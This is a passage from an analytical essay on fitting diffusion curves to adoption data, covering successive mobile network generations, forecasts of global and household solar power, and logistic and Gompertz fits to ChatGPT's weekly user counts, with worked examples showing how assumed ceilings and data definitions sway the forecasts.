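The fixed-effect ceilings were already below the 1998 counts, which probably include some analogue phones, but not enough to explain the gap in Italy. The ceilings based on country data did better, although none came near the later totals. The forecasts were still useful a few years ahead. The version with country data was more accurate up to three years ahead. At four years, it had to rely on forecasts of income and charges, and the fixed-effect version was more accurate.

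A more direct approach would add one country's adoption total to another's equation. Boswijk and colleagues show that this helps little because both totals follow S-curves that rise together, so fitting can't separate the neighbour's effect from that of time. In simulations, ordinary Bass models fitted to each country separately reproduced the linked curves almost perfectly. Their model links only the deviations from each country's curve, so a bad year in one country can slow sales in another.

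### From one network to the next

Mobile users also move from one generation of networks to the next, and a single S-curve for 3G cannot fall when subscribers leave for 4G. The three curves that Jha and Saha fitted to 3G in Britain put the ceiling at 47 or 48 million, but in September 2016 there were only 32.1 million 3G subscriptions and 44.4 million for 4G.

John Norton and Frank Bass had dealt with this problem in 1987. In the Norton–Bass model each generation has its own Bass curve, F₁, F₂ or F₃, which starts at its launch. The first generation has a potential of m₁ users, and each later one adds new users, m₂ and m₃, while taking over those of its predecessors. For three generations:

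2G users = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

3G users = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)(1 − F₃)

4G users = F₃[m₃ + F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)]

In the second equation, m₁F₁ is the number of people who have adopted 2G. A share F₂ of them, and of the m₂ new users, has adopted 3G, and a share F₃ of those 3G users has since moved on to 4G. The table uses invented potentials of 50, 10 and 5 million.

| F₁, F₂, F₃ | 2G (millions) | 3G (millions) | 4G (millions) | All users (millions) |
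|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 0 | 49.0 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.3 | 10.0 | 33.6 | 15.9 | 59.5 |
| 1, 1, 0.8 | 0 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 64.0 |

The total ceiling rises from 50 to 65 million as new generations arrive, and each older network gains users and then loses them. The drawback is that another ceiling must be estimated for each generation, with the least data for the newest.

Norton and Bass kept p and q the same for every generation, so values estimated for an old network can be used to forecast a new one. Islam and Meade tested a version with separate values on Slovenia and Slovakia, pooling five or six years of data. The coefficient of imitation was 1.05 for analogue phones and 0.62 for digital ones. These preliminary results come from two small countries, but they suggest that the speed at which one network spreads can be a poor predictor of the next. In a forecast made before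 5G's launch, Jha and Saha assumed that it would spread much as 4G had, and gave it almost the same ceiling in Britain, 65.5 million against 65.6 million for 4G.

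## Solar power: forecasts made during rapid growth

Solar power shows no sign of levelling off, whereas mobile phone adoption in Greece was nearly complete by the time researchers compared the curves. The world installed a record 511 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) of solar capacity in 2025, bringing the total to about 2,400 GW, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures cited in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026). Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from 5.5 per cent in 2023 to 6.9 per cent in 2024 and 8.7 per cent in 2025, according to the think tank Ember.

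An early attempt to forecast this market used the Bass model. After its 1980 survey on solar batteries, the US Department of Energy planned to delay launch until the technology satisfied its users and the imitation coefficient q had risen, according to the University of Notre Dame. Waiting made sense if engineers could improve the product before launch, but solar panels have become cheaper largely because factories made more of them, so delaying sales also delays some of the improvement.

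Later forecasters have used other methods. Energy agencies build scenarios from assumptions about policy and cost, some researchers extrapolate past growth and cost declines together, and others fit S-curves to each country's data.

### Agency scenarios

In 2009, when the world had 23 GW of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 GW for 2030 (*The Economist*, 2024). The world passed 244 GW in 2016 and installed twice that amount in 2025 alone. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how the world will replace ageing panels and turbines, notes that IEA scenarios have consistently underestimated solar growth.

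These scenarios work out the consequences of given policies, and governments kept adding new ones, so part of the gap is not a forecasting error. The errors in cost projections are harder to excuse. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by energy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate gives a 23 per cent reduction, compared with 80 per cent at the actual rate.

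One reason may be that such models find the cheapest energy system that meets demand and, according to *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026), have difficulty representing innovation and feedback between deployment and politics.

### Extending past growth

Way and colleagues forecast costs with Wright's law, an empirical rule that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels the fall is roughly 20 per cent. If cumulative capacity grows by 27 per cent a year, it doubles about every three years, and costs fall by about 7 per cent a year. The method gives a range of likely costs for any path of production, but the path is an assumption. In their fast scenario, solar, wind and batteries keep growing at recent rates for about a decade and then slow down.

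The assumption matters a great deal. The table extends several growth rates to 2025, using approximate IRENA capacities of 225 GW for 2015 and 720 GW for 2020. The first row spreads the IEA's projected increase evenly from 2009 to 2030.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Capacity in 2025 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA projection of 2009 | 12% | 140 |
| Recorded growth, 2009–2015 | 46% | 10,000 |
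| Recorded growth, 2015–2020 | 26% | 2,300 |
| Recorded capacity | | 2,400 |

Extending the growth of 2015 to 2020 would have produced a forecast about 4 per cent too low. The same method applied five years earlier gave four times the actual capacity, because growth had been faster when the industry was small.

The good result may not last either. Capacity grew by 27 per cent in 2025, but yearly installations rose by only 13 per cent, from about 452 GW in 2024. If installations keep growing more slowly than capacity, capacity's percentage growth will fall.

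The limit of extrapolation is easier to see in market shares. According to an article on Trellis, a news site about sustainable business, solar and wind together would supply all the world's electricity by 2033 if their share kept growing by 15 per cent a year, as it had from 2015 to 2020. Starting from Ember's figure of 9.4 per cent for 2020, the same growth rate gives a date nearer 2037. It also gives a share of 19 per cent for 2025, when the recorded share was 17.1 per cent.

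### Fitting one curve per country

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, looked instead at how fast individual countries had expanded these sources. They fitted S-curves to solar and wind power in the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for about 95 per cent of the world's electricity. They counted solar as taking off in a country once it supplied 1 per cent of electricity, because earlier growth is erratic. The maximum yearly growth, G, is the slope of the fitted curve at its inflection point. On a logistic curve G is kL/4, where L is the ceiling as a percentage of the country's electricity.

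Suppose that solar's share in a country grows fastest, at 0.6 percentage points a year, when it reaches 3 per cent. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so the ceiling is 6 per cent, with k = 0.4. A Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37 per cent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is 8.2 per cent. The peak growth rate, G, is 0.6 on both curves because it describes growth that has already happened, whereas the ceiling depends on future growth.

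A country where growth is still accelerating has no measurable G. Cherp and his team therefore used the countries past their inflection points to judge how fast the others, and the world as a whole, were likely to grow. This works only if late adopters do not grow faster than early ones, which they might, since they can buy cheaper panels and learn from others' mistakes. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the team reports that late adopters had not reached higher maximum rates. Solar seemed to grow more slowly in them, whether or not the analysis allowed for sunshine, income and fossil fuel exports. The team's explanation is that whatever had delayed solar in these countries, such as unfavourable politics, also slowed its later growth.

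For solar, G averaged 0.6 per cent of total electricity supply per year, and was between 0.4 and 0.9 in the middle half of countries. Among large countries Japan was fastest at 1.1, and Chile, a smaller market, reached 1.8. Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5 °C required worldwide solar growth above 1.4 per cent of electricity supply per year, and a quarter required more than 3.3. Cherp and colleagues concluded that it might be hard for the world to match the fastest countries.

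But the world's solar share rose by 1.4 percentage points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025, so the world has now matched Chile's record. The sample probably made the limits look lower than they were, because the averages included countries that had passed their inflection points by 2021, after an early and low peak in growth, but left out those still accelerating toward a higher peak. The finding about late adopters has the same weakness, since a late adopter had a measurable maximum only if its growth had already stopped accelerating.

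### When growth resumes

An apparent inflection point may also be temporary. In the sample shown by Jakhmola and colleagues, growth of solar or onshore wind power slowed and then resumed at a similar or lower speed in Mexico, the United States, India and Japan, and at a higher speed in Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China. New subsidies, market rules or government investment in the grid can start another pulse of growth.

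A bilogistic curve, which is the sum of two logistic curves, can describe such a history:

f = L₁/(1 + e^(−k₁(t − t₁))) + L₂/(1 + e^(−k₂(t − t₂)))

Suppose that k is 0.8 for both pulses. The first has a ceiling of 4 per cent and its midpoint in year 5, and the second has a ceiling of 8 per cent and its midpoint in year 13. In year 8 solar's share is 3.8 per cent and its growth has fallen to less than half its peak, so a forecaster fitting a single logistic would expect the share to level off at little more than 4 per cent. The share actually reaches 8 per cent in year 13 and eventually 12 per cent. The maximum growth measured by year 8 is also too low, at 0.8 points a year compared with 1.6 in the second pulse. G doesn't depend much on the choice of curve, but a later pulse can exceed it.

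*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet, 2026) describes an extreme case from the register of solar installations in Catalonia. A first wave of growth from 2013 stopped at 41 installations in September 2015, shortly before Spain introduced a tax on electricity that larger owners generated for their own use. Households were exempt but stopped installing panels too, probably because the public debate had confused them. A logistic curve fits this wave very well and gives a ceiling of 41.8 installations, with a standard error of 0.4 that measures only how closely the points follow the curve. Growth resumed in June 2016, and eight years later there were 112,086 installations.

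*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026), by the same team as the *Probabilistic projections*, concludes that national growth does not follow an ideal S-curve. Growth accelerates briefly, until a technology supplies about 3 per cent of electricity, and then stays roughly steady for a long period, typically at around 0.7 percentage points a year, with pulses up and down. The team tested measures based on this pattern on past data and found that they forecast better than fitted S-curve parameters. It also regards peak growth in the leading countries as a reliable upper bound for the world. In 2025 world growth reached the bound that Chile had set in the 2021 data, so the next few years will test this claim, unless the leading countries have since raised the bound.

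Jakhmola's team built a model called PROLONG to turn national histories into a world forecast. It simulates 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries, in which solar takes off at different dates and follows noisy logistic or bilogistic curves. The team trained a quantile random forest, a machine-learning method, on these worlds to predict the eventual global curve from the values of k and G in the early countries. They then fed in the values from real countries to get a range of global forecasts.

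Using data up to 2015, PROLONG projected that solar would supply 4.8 per cent of the world's electricity in 2023, with a middle range of 3.6 to 6.3 per cent. The recorded share was 5.5 per cent, within that range. The model also did better than global logistic and exponential curves for wind, gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile telephones. However, its designers already knew the later figures, as Marchetti and Nakicenovic did when they ran their test on data from 1900 to 1920.

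PROLONG's real forecast looks less secure. Its central figure for solar in 2030 is 12.3 per cent, with a middle range of 10.6 to 14.8. From 8.7 per cent in 2025, solar would need to grow by only 0.7 points a year to reach the central figure, and by 1.2 to reach the top of the range. Growth would have to slow at once from the 1.8 points of 2025. Many countries have slowed that abruptly, but the world as a whole has not.

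### Two studies of households

Souyris and colleagues examined a much smaller market, the homes served by the electric utility of Austin, Texas. Between 2004 and 2013, 2,724 households installed solar panels. The team used house size, home value, tree cover and sunlight to estimate that 42,384 households could benefit from panels. They fitted several models to the 33 quarters up to early 2012 and forecast the next five.

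In their preferred model, a household that has not yet installed panels compares doing so now with waiting another quarter. The value of installing now is

baseline + α × (net present value) + γ × (neighbours with panels) + personal taste + chance

The net present value is the discounted savings on electricity bills minus the cost after rebates and tax credits. Neighbours are households within a mile. Households also form expectations about future costs and future neighbours, so they can decide to install sooner if they expect a rebate to end. For a suburban home worth less than 300,000 dollars, one more neighbour with panels has about the same effect on the decision to install as an extra 170 dollars of net present value.

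The errors below are averages over the five test quarters, as a percentage of the actual number of new adopters.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Households look ahead at costs and neighbours | 15.6% |
| Hazard model for individual households | 21.8% |
| Households look ahead at costs only | 26.4% |
| Households do not look ahead | 43.4% |
| Bass curve fitted to quarterly totals | 47.2% |

The Bass curve failed because adoption had barely begun and the data had no S-shape yet. The fitted values, p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 per quarter, imply that new adoptions would peak in 2028, about 24 years after the start. Baek and colleagues derived a limit on the precision of early estimates. By that limit, the standard error of the estimated ceiling in a market of this size would be about half the ceiling, even with data on all 2,724 adopters.

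The comparison somewhat overstates the household model's advantage. Souyris and colleagues tried 30 versions and chose the one with the lowest error in the test quarters, so those quarters were no longer entirely out of sample. The result also depends on how the formula includes the number of neighbours. When they replaced that number with its logarithm, the error rose to 54.7 per cent, worse than the Bass curve. Still, the hazard model also had a much lower error than the Bass curve, so individual data probably did help.

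The Catalan study's results are much more favourable to simple curves. Callau-Boix and colleagues counted installations below 10 kilowatts as residential, which gave 102,858 homes by May 2024. They fitted the logistic and Bass models to the monthly totals from June 2016. Both fitted curves have q = 1.46 a year, a ceiling of 118,600 and an inflection point at the end of January 2023. The Bass model's p is 0.0000, with a standard error of 0.0019. Since p makes no difference to the fit, the logistic has a lower, and so better, Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters (816.9 against 821.5).

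The two studies differ mainly in how much of the curve their data cover. Austin's series ended when 6 per cent of potential adopters had panels, whereas Catalonia's continued for 16 months after the peak. When Callau-Boix and colleagues removed recent months from their data, the estimates were stable only if the remaining data included the peak. The Austin team measured forecast errors, while the Catalan team measured how well the curves matched the data they were fitted to. The Bass model might have done well on that measure in Austin too.

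A p of zero is also weak evidence that imitation drove adoption. The Catalan fit starts when a few homes already had panels, so the model can produce growth without p. Adoption may also have risen because electricity prices were high from late 2021 to autumn 2023 and the Catalan government took applications for solar subsidies over almost the same period.

Callau-Boix and colleagues measured such influences by dividing each month's actual growth by the growth the logistic predicts. The ratio was above 1 in late 2022 and early 2023. It followed the price of electricity with a delay of about ten months, and followed Google searches for the price of electricity even more closely, with a delay of two months. They conclude that public concern about prices mattered more than the prices themselves. The inflection point of January 2023 fell within an energy crisis, so part of the later decline in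 growth may be due to the end of the crisis rather than the market becoming saturated.

The fitted curve predicts about 5,100 new residential installations in 2025 and fewer than 2,000 in total after that. The Catalan energy institute recorded 6,519 new installations below 5 kilowatts alone in 2025, and another 6,967 between 5 and 25 kilowatts, some of which were also small enough to count as residential, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Catalonia connects 40 self-consumption solar installations per day*. By the end of the year Catalonia had 138,419 installations of all kinds, of which 85.8 per cent, or about 118,800, were domestic. This definition of "domestic" differs slightly from the study's, but the residential total will probably pass the curve's ceiling in 2026 if it has not already.

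New installations of all kinds did fall, from 42,000 in 2023 to 14,873 in 2025. In Spain as a whole, though, residential installations rose slightly in 2025, according to APPA Renovables' *El autoconsumo consolida su aportación pero encadena tres años de contracción* (2026). PV Tech's *Self-consumption keeps falling in Spain, sector adds 611MW in H1 2025* attributes the rise in the first half of the year to the blackout that April, which happened too late to affect any curve fitted in 2024.

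### What a ceiling means for solar

The Catalan ceiling corresponds to about 12 per cent of residential buildings, so a shortage of roofs does not explain it. Adoption was lowest where many people live in apartment blocks, whose residents have to agree before anyone can use the roof. Simpler rules for shared installations could therefore raise the ceiling. Catalonia's energy plan targets about 500,000 installations by 2050, according to Clúster de l'Energia's *Catalonia surpasses 125,000 operational solar self-consumption installations*. Neither figure is a natural limit, because the target is a political decision and the fitted ceiling reflects the rules and prices of 2016 to 2024.

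Costs can also move the ceiling. Kleidon and colleagues describe a feedback in which cheaper panels raise demand and higher production lowers costs again, so subsidies are needed only to start the process. French nuclear power had no such feedback, since its costs rose as the country built more reactors. *Beyond 2050* lists a shortage of good sites and the difficulty of fitting solar power into the grid as factors that work against the feedback. In Spain in 2025, self-consumption systems wasted 2,183 gigawatt-hours, about a sixth of what they could have produced. Owners also installed 339 megawatt-hours of batteries that year, more than twice as much as in 2024, which should reduce the waste.

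The ceiling, K, changes with demand for electricity even if nothing else does. Kleidon and colleagues set K equal to a country's total electricity generation, which in China rose from just over 1,000 to more than 10,000 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2024. Dividing solar output by total generation gives a fixed ceiling of 100 per cent, but a rising share does not mean that fossil fuel use is falling. Cherp points out in Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* that renewables in India and China would have to grow faster than demand to push out fossil fuels.

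The assumed ceiling makes a large difference to forecasts for 2050. With a ceiling of 100 per cent for solar and wind together, the log-odds of their share from 2020 to 2025 give k = 0.14 a year, which implies half the world's electricity in about 2037 and 86 per cent in 2050. PROLONG's central projections for 2050 add up to 47 per cent, with 21 from solar and 26 from onshore wind. PROLONG leaves out offshore wind, but that is unlikely to account for the 39-point gap.

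Some modellers take the ceiling from a policy target. *Transmission grid extensions during the build-up of a fully renewable pan-European electricity* (2013) fitted logistic curves to each European country's past wind and solar shares together with its targets for later years. For countries that had hardly started, the high targets for 2050 produced curves that rose almost vertically. The study therefore capped yearly growth at the rate needed to replace worn-out equipment in the final system, assuming a lifetime of 20 years. A country with a final solar share of 30 per cent could then add at most 1.5 points a year.

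If the world kept installing 511 GW a year and panels lasted 25 years, capacity would level off at about 12,800 GW, more than five times the 2025 total. With a 30-year lifetime, it would level off at about 15,300 GW.

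## ChatGPT: fitting a curve to the first years of use

Forecasters have yearly solar power statistics for most countries, but only a handful of round numbers for ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI usually announces these numbers after passing them. The fullest account is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million at its developer conference in October 2025. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

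### Two counts and an assumed ceiling

Two counts are enough to fit a logistic curve if the ceiling is assumed. In October 2025 a forecaster could use 100 million users on 6 November 2023, when OpenAI held its first developer conference, and 800 million on 6 October 2025. If the ceiling is 1.5 billion, the odds are 0.1/1.4 and 0.8/0.7. The log-odds rise from −2.64 to 0.13 in 1.92 years, so k is 1.45 a year. The curve then gives log-odds of 1.55 on 29 September 2026, or 1.24 billion users.

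| Assumed ceiling | k per year | End of 2025 (billions) | 29 September 2026 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.45 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| 2 billion | 1.32 | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| 5 billion | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| None (exponential growth) | 1.09 | 1.03 | 2.32 |

The September count of 1.2 billion was closest to the forecast with the lowest ceiling. But all four curves were too high for the end of 2025, since ChatGPT did not reach 900 million until late February 2026, according to CTV News. OpenAI was also too optimistic. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had aimed for a billion by the end of 2025, which matches the curve with a ceiling of 5 billion. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* puts the delay at seven months and mentions a user backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition.

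### One curve through three counts

The logistic curve through all three counts has a ceiling of 1.42 billion. Its growth rate is 1.48 a year, which gives a takeover time of three years. Its inflection point falls in early August 2025. On this curve, ChatGPT had reached 85 per cent of its ceiling by September 2026 and had little growth left.

This is weak evidence of saturation. A logistic curve has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through almost any three counts whose growth is slowing, which leaves no data to test the fit. The estimate also changes with the last count, as Van den Bulte and Lilien found for other products. The table keeps the 2023 and October 2025 counts and changes only the third.

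| Third count | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 900 million, late February 2026 | 1.02 billion |
| 1 billion, 31 July 2026 | 1.09 billion |
| 1.2 billion, 29 September 2026 | 1.42 billion |

Each fitted ceiling is between 9 and 18 per cent above the last count. A curve fitted at the end of July would have shown ChatGPT close to its ceiling, but two months later the count was 110 million above that ceiling.

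The shape of the curve is another assumption. A Gompertz curve also passes exactly through the three counts, but its ceiling is 1.92 billion. The next table compares both curves with the figures left out of the fit.

| Date | Reported (millions) | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2024 | almost 350 | 382 | 428 |
| End of July 2025 | over 700 | 704 | 718 |
| Late February 2026 | 900 | 991 | 971 |
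| 31 July 2026 | over 1,000 | 1,151 | 1,140 |

The logistic fits better up to 2025, but both curves are far too high in the first half of 2026. Reported growth slowed to about 20 million users a month between October and July and then jumped to about 100 million a month. Some of the jump may come from how the figures were announced, because "over a billion" is only a lower limit. The jump could also be a second pulse of growth like those in national solar markets, in which case no single S-curve describes the series.

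Rounding adds to the uncertainty: if 1.2 billion stands for anything from 1.15 to 1.25 billion, the logistic ceiling can be anywhere from 1.32 to 1.53 billion. Newer figures have not settled the choice of curve. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relays a Bloomberg report of 3 December 2026 that ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. For that date, the logistic gives 1.24 billion and the Gompertz 1.26 billion. For the end of 2027, they give 1.38 and 1.55 billion, far enough apart for a rounded figure to distinguish them.

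### What the count measures

Chatterji and colleagues count weekly users by login address for people who sign in and by browser cookie for those who don't. Someone who signs in with both a private and a work address counts twice, and so does someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without signing in. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count to exceed the number of people somewhat, but do not estimate by how much. Mobile subscription counts also included some people more than once, which made ceilings of one subscription per inhabitant far too low.

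The definition of a user has probably changed too. The 100 million of 2023 were signed-in users, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024. Chatterji and colleagues also leave out business and university plans. According to CTV News, the billion that OpenAI announced in July 2026 covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, and the word "collective" suggests that the September figure did as well. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives ChatGPT Work and Codex together just over 35 million weekly users. Subtracting all of them would lower the fitted ceiling only from 1.42 to 1.34 billion.

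The choice between weekly and monthly user counts matters more. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites the estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. That was a monthly figure, and the weekly count was still around 100 million in November 2023. A forecaster who mixed the two would have concluded that ChatGPT stopped growing for most of its first year.

ChatGPT's curve can also flatten while the total number of chatbot users keeps rising, if some people switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot. Similarly, 3G subscriptions fell when customers moved to 4G. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS, and many people use both chatbots.

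Weekly use also differs from adoption as the Bass model defines it. A household that has bought its first television remains an adopter permanently, but people can stop using ChatGPT. The weekly count therefore leaves out past users who have stopped or who skipped that week, and it can rise when they return, even if nobody new adopts.

It also doesn't show how much people use the program. Consumers sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025, nearly six times as many. The number of weekly users doubled in the eight months to July 2025, which is equivalent to growing about 2.8 times in a year, so messages grew roughly twice as fast. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. That sample excludes people who sent nothing for 28 days after creating an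 account, which probably raises the average. The number of messages, and the computing power they need, may keep growing even if the number of users levels off.

### How the question changes the answer

Surveys count people instead of accounts, but their results depend on the wording.

| Group and date | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, July 2023 | Ever used ChatGPT | 18% |
| US adults, February 2024 | Ever used ChatGPT | 23% |
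| US adults, late 2024 | Used ChatGPT | 28% |
| US adults aged 18–64, late 2024 | Used any generative AI | 45% |
| US adults aged 18–64, August 2025 | Used any generative AI | about 54% |
| Respondents to an Italian survey, 2025 | Used a chatbot | 80% |

The figures for 2023 and February 2024 come from the Pew Research Center. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) quotes them along with the 45 per cent figure, and Chatterji and colleagues cite the 28 per cent figure. The two results for late 2024 differ by 17 points, mainly because one survey question covers a single product and the other a whole category. The narrower age range also raises the 45 per cent figure if, as seems likely, people over 64 use chatbots less.

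Such differences can ruin a fit. Suppose an analyst fits one curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent to two points, 23 per cent in February 2024 and 45 per cent about nine months later. The log-odds rise by 1.01, so k is 1.34 a year and the takeover time is just over three years. If the second point is instead 28 per cent, which at least concerns the same product as the first, k is 0.35 a year and the takeover time is more than twelve years.

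*Generative AI in Higher Education* asked students at a liberal arts college when they had started using AI for their studies. By autumn 2024, 82.7 per cent had adopted it, meaning that they used it that semester. Another 6 per cent had used it earlier and stopped, so counting everyone who had ever used it would have given nearly 89 per cent. Adoption among these students is a poor guide to adoption in the whole country. The Italian result, from *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), may also come from an unusually digital group, since 94 per cent of the respondents used machine translation.

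Researchers can record what people do instead of asking them. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) dates a household's adoption from its first visit to ChatGPT in browsing data from home computers. This avoids errors from faulty memory, but the data miss people who use only the phone app. The study counts a household as an adopter even if it never returns, because the household may have moved to the app or to another chatbot.

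Business surveys give a much slower curve. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic to nine yearly results, from 2017 to 2025, of the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of companies using AI. The growth rate was 0.25 a year, which gives a takeover time of nearly 18 years, compared with three for ChatGPT. But the survey covers every kind of machine learning and analytics, so a company that had long used software to predict its sales already counted as an adopter when ChatGPT appeared. The fit is also poor, with an r² of 0.70, while the lowest among Griliches's 31 states was 0.89.

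### Published curves and forecasts

Formal models of how AI spreads are still rare. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) lists a Bass model of AI patents, an epidemic model of more than 380,000 companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and a few studies of single organisations. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) proposes a mathematical framework in which the adoption curve shifts upward as an AI tool gets more reliable, works inside people's existing software and carries out tasks by itself. If the curve can shift, early user counts do not determine its ceiling.

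*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* uses logistic curves to project how AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will affect jobs. It assumes a growth rate of 0.85 a year instead of estimating one from adoption data, and treats the 0.25 from the McKinsey series as a lower bound. Its fit to the other series, the share of American job advertisements that mention AI, gave a rate of 0.13 and an inflection point in 2030. The three rates imply takeover times of 5, 18 and 34 years, so the data hardly restrict the projection.

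Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted Gompertz curves to language models, mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars. For language models they found b = 0.927, c = 1.31 and an r² of 0.87, and described the result as "hyper-growth" without the usual slow start. With b below 1, the curve starts at e^(−0.927), or 40 per cent of its ceiling. This is already past the Gompertz inflection point at 37 per cent, so the lower part of the S is missing. The data count the speakers of every language that at least one conversational model covers, rather than the people who use one. A single model released in a hundred languages can therefore add a billion "adopters" overnight, whether or not any of them tries it.

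In 2023, the research firm Insider Intelligence, now called EMARKETER, forecast that 25.5 per cent of Americans would use ChatGPT by 2025, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Forecasts Use To Grow Nearly 900% In 2023*. The firm also expected ChatGPT to have 75.2 per cent of all generative AI users by then. Together, the two figures imply that 34 per cent of the population, or about 115 million people, would use some form of generative AI. These forecasts can be checked against later surveys.

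The survey figure of 54 per cent for August 2025 covers only the roughly 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, so it represents about 111 million people, before adding teenagers and pensioners. The forecast was therefore close, and probably somewhat low. But it looked only two years ahead, and would have been much the same whether the ceiling was set at half the population or all of it.

### Personal computers and the internet

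*Adopted faster than any technology in history* summarises a working paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard, who compared generative AI with earlier technologies in the United States. Counting from the first mass-market product, it gives these times to reach 40 per cent:

| Technology | Years to 40 per cent |
|---|---|
| Personal computer | 17 |
| Smartphone | 6 |
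| Internet | 4 |
| Generative AI | 2 |

The ranking is probably right, but the gaps depend on the starting dates and on who counts as a user. People used the internet for years before the first mass-market browsers, and language models existed before ChatGPT. The article also compares the 22 years that computers took to reach 70 per cent of households with the 33 months that "ChatGPT" took to reach 54 per cent of adults. The second figure is for all generative AI, and it measures how many people use a service, while the first measures how many homes own a machine.

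The technologies also differed in upfront cost. A household had to spend a large sum on its first computer, whereas anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free. Generative AI could spread quickly partly because computers, phones and the internet were already widespread.

A fast start is also weak evidence of a high ceiling. Among the durables Bass studied, record players spread fastest but had a smaller estimated market than refrigerators, which spread much more slowly.
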